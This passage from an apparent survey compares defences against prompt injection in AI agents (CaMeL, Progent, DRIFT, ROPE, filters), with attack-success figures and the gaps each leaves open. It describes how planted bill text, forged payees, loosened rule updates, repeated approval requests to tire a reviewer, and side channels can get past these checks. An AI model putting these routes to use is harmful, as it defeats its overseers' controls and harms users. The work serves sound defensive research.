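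2. The interpreter opens the file and labels its contents with their source.
3. The second model extracts the account number and amount, which keep that label.
4. Before the payment, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy on which sources may supply a payee.
5. If the policy accepts the file as a source, the payment goes ahead. If not, the interpreter blocks it or the user has to confirm it.

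A planted request for a second payment has no effect, because the program contains only one payment and its author never read the file. A false account number on the bill is harder to stop, because it carries the same label as a genuine one. If the policy accepts the file, the agent will pay a forged bill, but rejecting it will leave a genuine bill unpaid until the user intervenes.

### Progent: rules for each tool call

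Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, keep the agent's ordinary loop and check every tool call against a list of rules. Each rule names a tool and the arguments it may receive. Ordinary code does the checking and blocks any call that matches no rule. A language model writes the rules, since a developer can't prepare them for every possible request. For the bill, the steps might be:

1. The rule-writing model reads the user's request and the list of tools. It allows the agent to read that one file and make a payment.
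2. The agent reads the file, which the rules permit.
3. The rule-writing model reads the bill and proposes an update that allows payments only to the account number on it.
4. A solver, which is a program that checks logical formulas, compares the old rules with the new ones.
5. The agent proposes the payment, and Progent lets it through if the arguments match the updated rules.

Step 4 is there because the rule-writing model has now read untrusted text and could be under the attacker's influence. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that the current policy P allows, and P′ is the proposed policy, the update is a narrowing when

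A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

Progent automatically applies updates that tighten its rules, and the user must approve any others. If the planted text leads the model to allow a password change, the solver detects the new permission and the user can refuse it. But the solver only checks whether the rules became tighter. If the bill shows the wrong account number, Progent would still automatically apply an update that limits payments to that account. Shi and colleagues say that Progent can't stop attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs.

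In tests on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Progent cut attack success from 39.9% to 1.0% with every expansion approved automatically, to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the rules, no attacks succeeded, and only 6% of updates needed approval. However, the researchers left out two attacker goals that steer the agent towards a different hotel, because they considered such attacks unrealistic and outside Progent's scope.

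### DRIFT and ROPE

*DRIFT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has one language model plan the tool calls in advance and another judge risky departures from the plan. It also uses a filter to mask suspicious instructions in tool outputs. *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses fixed code to check that each sensitive value, such as a payee, appears in a source the task permits. That source can be the user's request, an authenticated sender the user named or the user's own records.

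ROPE is stricter than Progent about the bill. It rejects an account number that appears only in an unsigned file, even when the user named the file. This blocks a forged bill, but also a genuine one from a new supplier. ROPE can still allow payment to a supplier whose account number appears in the user's past payments, if the rule for that task accepts those records.

### Results under adaptive attacks

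The AutoDojo tests used the same adaptive attack against these defences and several filters. The table shows the results for GPT-4o mini in three AgentDojo environments.

| Defence | Benign utility | Attack success, fixed | Attack success, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| PIGuard (detector) | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter (rewriting filter) | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% |
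| Progent | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| DRIFT | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| ROPE | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% |
| CaMeL | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

All four action-restricting defences resisted the adaptive attack better than both filters. DRIFT was the only one of the four whose attack success rate increased, and the rate more than doubled on each of the five models in the study. Ma and colleagues attribute the increase to the language model that DRIFT uses to look for instructions that conflict with the user's task, which makes DRIFT partly a filter.

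ROPE differed most from filters in Banking, where PIGuard had done worst. No adaptive attack there got past ROPE. ROPE's benign utility there was 50.0%, one task below the undefended agent's 56.3%.

Filters did worst on tasks where the user leaves the action to outside text. In the main AutoDojo results, attacks against Progent, DRIFT and ROPE succeeded at most 11% of the time at every level of task specification, on all three models. Progent and DRIFT held up partly because, on many of the most open tasks, they allowed only tools that read data. This also stops the agent from taking actions that the outside text legitimately asks for. Attacks on Progent succeeded more often in other tests. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, the rate was 20.8% on the most open cases, although that was only 5 of 24. On AgentDyn, with GPT-4o mini, it was 15.8%.

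The ROPE paper also used AutoDojo's attacker on AgentDyn, with a larger model. When Qwen3-235B was the agent, DRIFT's attack success rate rose from 7.1% to 28.5%, while ROPE's hardly changed. This fits ROPE's design, because its check doesn't depend on the wording of untrusted text, so rewording an injection can't make it accept a value it would otherwise reject. The injection can still influence which calls the agent attempts, and the agent may misuse a value that ROPE accepts. Several of the same researchers built both AutoDojo and ROPE, so an outside team still needs to test ROPE.

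Narisetty and colleagues ran a more independent test of Progent in June 2026, using Qwen2.5-7B as both the agent and the model that writes its rules. They also wrote an attack on Progent's rule updates.

| Environment | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
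| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent held up, but the test used only one weak model and one handwritten template. The template took Progent's design into account, but no search program revised it after failures, so the test was much easier than the ones that broke most filters. The new wording may also have made the agent less likely to obey, which would explain why attack success in Slack fell. Workspace adds nothing to the comparison, because the undefended agent resisted every attack there. The researchers' company also builds tools of this kind, but the researchers say the result doesn't establish that Progent is robust.

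Action-restricting defences have generally had less adaptive testing than filters. None of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke was of this type. AutoDojo's attacker was also at a disadvantage against Progent and DRIFT, because it practised on versions that used a cheaper model for planning and rule-writing and was then tested on versions that used GPT-4o. It might have done better if it had practised on the GPT-4o versions.

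### What the restrictions cost

CaMeL reduces useful work on AgentDojo more than the other defences do, but the size of the loss depends on the model. With GPT-4o mini, benign utility fell from 66.7% to 26.3%. With OpenAI's stronger o3 model, Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for the undefended agent. A stronger model is probably better at writing a complete program before seeing any of the data.

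The losses are larger on AgentDyn's open-ended tasks, none of which CaMeL completed. Progent lowered benign utility by only 3.5 points on AgentDojo with GPT-4o mini, but on AgentDyn it cut utility from 46.7% to 6.7%. ROPE doesn't fix the sequence of calls in advance, and its utility on AgentDyn was much higher, at 43.3% in the AutoDojo tests and 36.7% in its own paper.

These defences also need more computation. CaMeL uses about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent, according to Narisetty and colleagues. In their own test, Progent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task, because a model had to write the rules and reconsider them after tool calls. Utility under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%.

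Defences that restrict actions also take work to set up. CaMeL needs a custom interpreter and separate policies for each type of application. AutoDojo doesn't test CaMeL on AgentDyn, partly because doing so would have required writing many policies. ROPE needs a list of every tool that can change something and every argument that could cause harm. Claude Opus 4.8 drafted this list for each test environment, and the researchers reviewed it. Progent is easier to add because it can sit between an existing agent and its tools without changes to the agent's code.

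Bhagwatkar and colleagues use these drawbacks to argue for filters. The Sanitizer needs only a prompt. On AgentDojo's fixed attacks, both it and CaMeL had an attack success rate of zero, but the Sanitizer's benign utility was about 20 points higher.

This is a good argument if attackers use only known texts. But CaMeL is the most expensive of the four alternatives, and the comparison leaves out adaptive attacks, 30.0% of which got past the Sanitizer in its developers' own test. Nobody has published a test of the Sanitizer and an action-restricting defence against the same adaptive attacker. DataFilter is the closest substitute for the Sanitizer. In the AutoDojo results above, it had almost the same benign utility as Progent but let through more than four times as many adaptive attacks.

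On AgentDyn, the agent completed 41.7% of its tasks with DataFilter and 6.7% with Progent. Adaptive attacks succeeded 36.6% of the time with DataFilter and 12.7% with Progent. A company whose agents do open-ended work might reasonably find Progent too restrictive, though ROPE's results suggest that action limits don't have to reduce task completion this much.

### What action limits leave open

The security of an action limit depends on its rules. In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026) wrote four sets of checks and tested each against 33 harmful variations of tool calls. A plain list of allowed tools let 27 through, basic checks on the arguments let through 18, stricter argument checks let through 6, and rules tied to the particular task let through 1. All four are fixed code outside the model, so that design alone is weak evidence that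 a defence is secure.

Having a language model write the rules saves labour but adds another way to get them wrong. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile text in a tool's output could lead Progent's update step to loosen the rules. Progent's approval step is meant to catch this, but works only if the approver notices the problem.

People may also tire of approving actions. Aljumaily and colleagues simulated a hijacked agent that repeatedly asked a human reviewer for approval, with no automatic checks behind the reviewer. The agent eventually got a severe action approved in at least 92.6% of runs, even when the simulated reviewer never tired. A fixed limit on requests per task restored some protection. The reviewer's error rates were assumptions, so the exact figure matters less than the effect of repeated requests.

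Defences that track sources also depend on correct labels. If a user pastes in a stranger's text, these defences would treat it as the user's own. They would make the same mistake with the link text in the SearchLeak attack on Copilot. ROPE relies on email systems to authenticate senders, and it would trust a message from a named colleague whose account an attacker had taken over.

Private data can also leak through side channels, where an outsider learns something about the data from how a program behaves. For instance, whether a program stops with an error may depend on a private value. CaMeL's developers demonstrated two such leaks in their own system. Blocking side channels is difficult because the defence would have to control everything an outsider can observe, as well as the arguments of each tool call.

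Some attacks, such as those that only change an assistant's advice, need no forbidden tool call. CaMeL and Progent both treat harm done by text alone as out of scope. A permitted action can also carry harmful content. In the simulation by Aljumaily and colleagues, the attacks that got past the strictest rules included a false report saved to an allowed file and a phishing link in an email that the agent was allowed to send.

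### Using filters and action limits together

Li and colleagues built DRIFT with both a filter and limits on actions because each can make up for some of the other's failures. An instruction to recommend a particular hotel in the final answer doesn't change any tool call, so DRIFT's plan can't stop it, but its masking step might remove it. If the masking step misses an instruction to send money, the plan may still block the payment.

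The simulation by Aljumaily and colleagues gives a rough idea of what a filter adds. With the strictest rules alone, about 4% of single attempts succeeded. Adding delimiters and a detector cut this to 0.3%, but also lowered task completion by about 4.5 points. The filters made no difference against a fully hijacked agent that tried every available attack. Such an agent still succeeded in 23.1% of cases, though never with a severe action, because the rules blocked all severe actions.

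Action limits also help models that already resist injections. Shi and colleagues found that adding Progent cut the success rate of fixed attacks from 6.8% to 0.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 4.8% to 0.3% for Meta SecAlign. Kurakin and colleagues used stronger attacks and hijacked even the most resistant model they tested, which makes the need for a second layer clearer.

With layered defences, the agent can fail because a filter raises a false alarm or because a rule is too strict. Developers can limit the second problem by applying strict rules only to tools that can do damage. ROPE, for example, always lets the agent use tools that only read data, and applies its checks to actions such as making payments, sending messages and deleting files.
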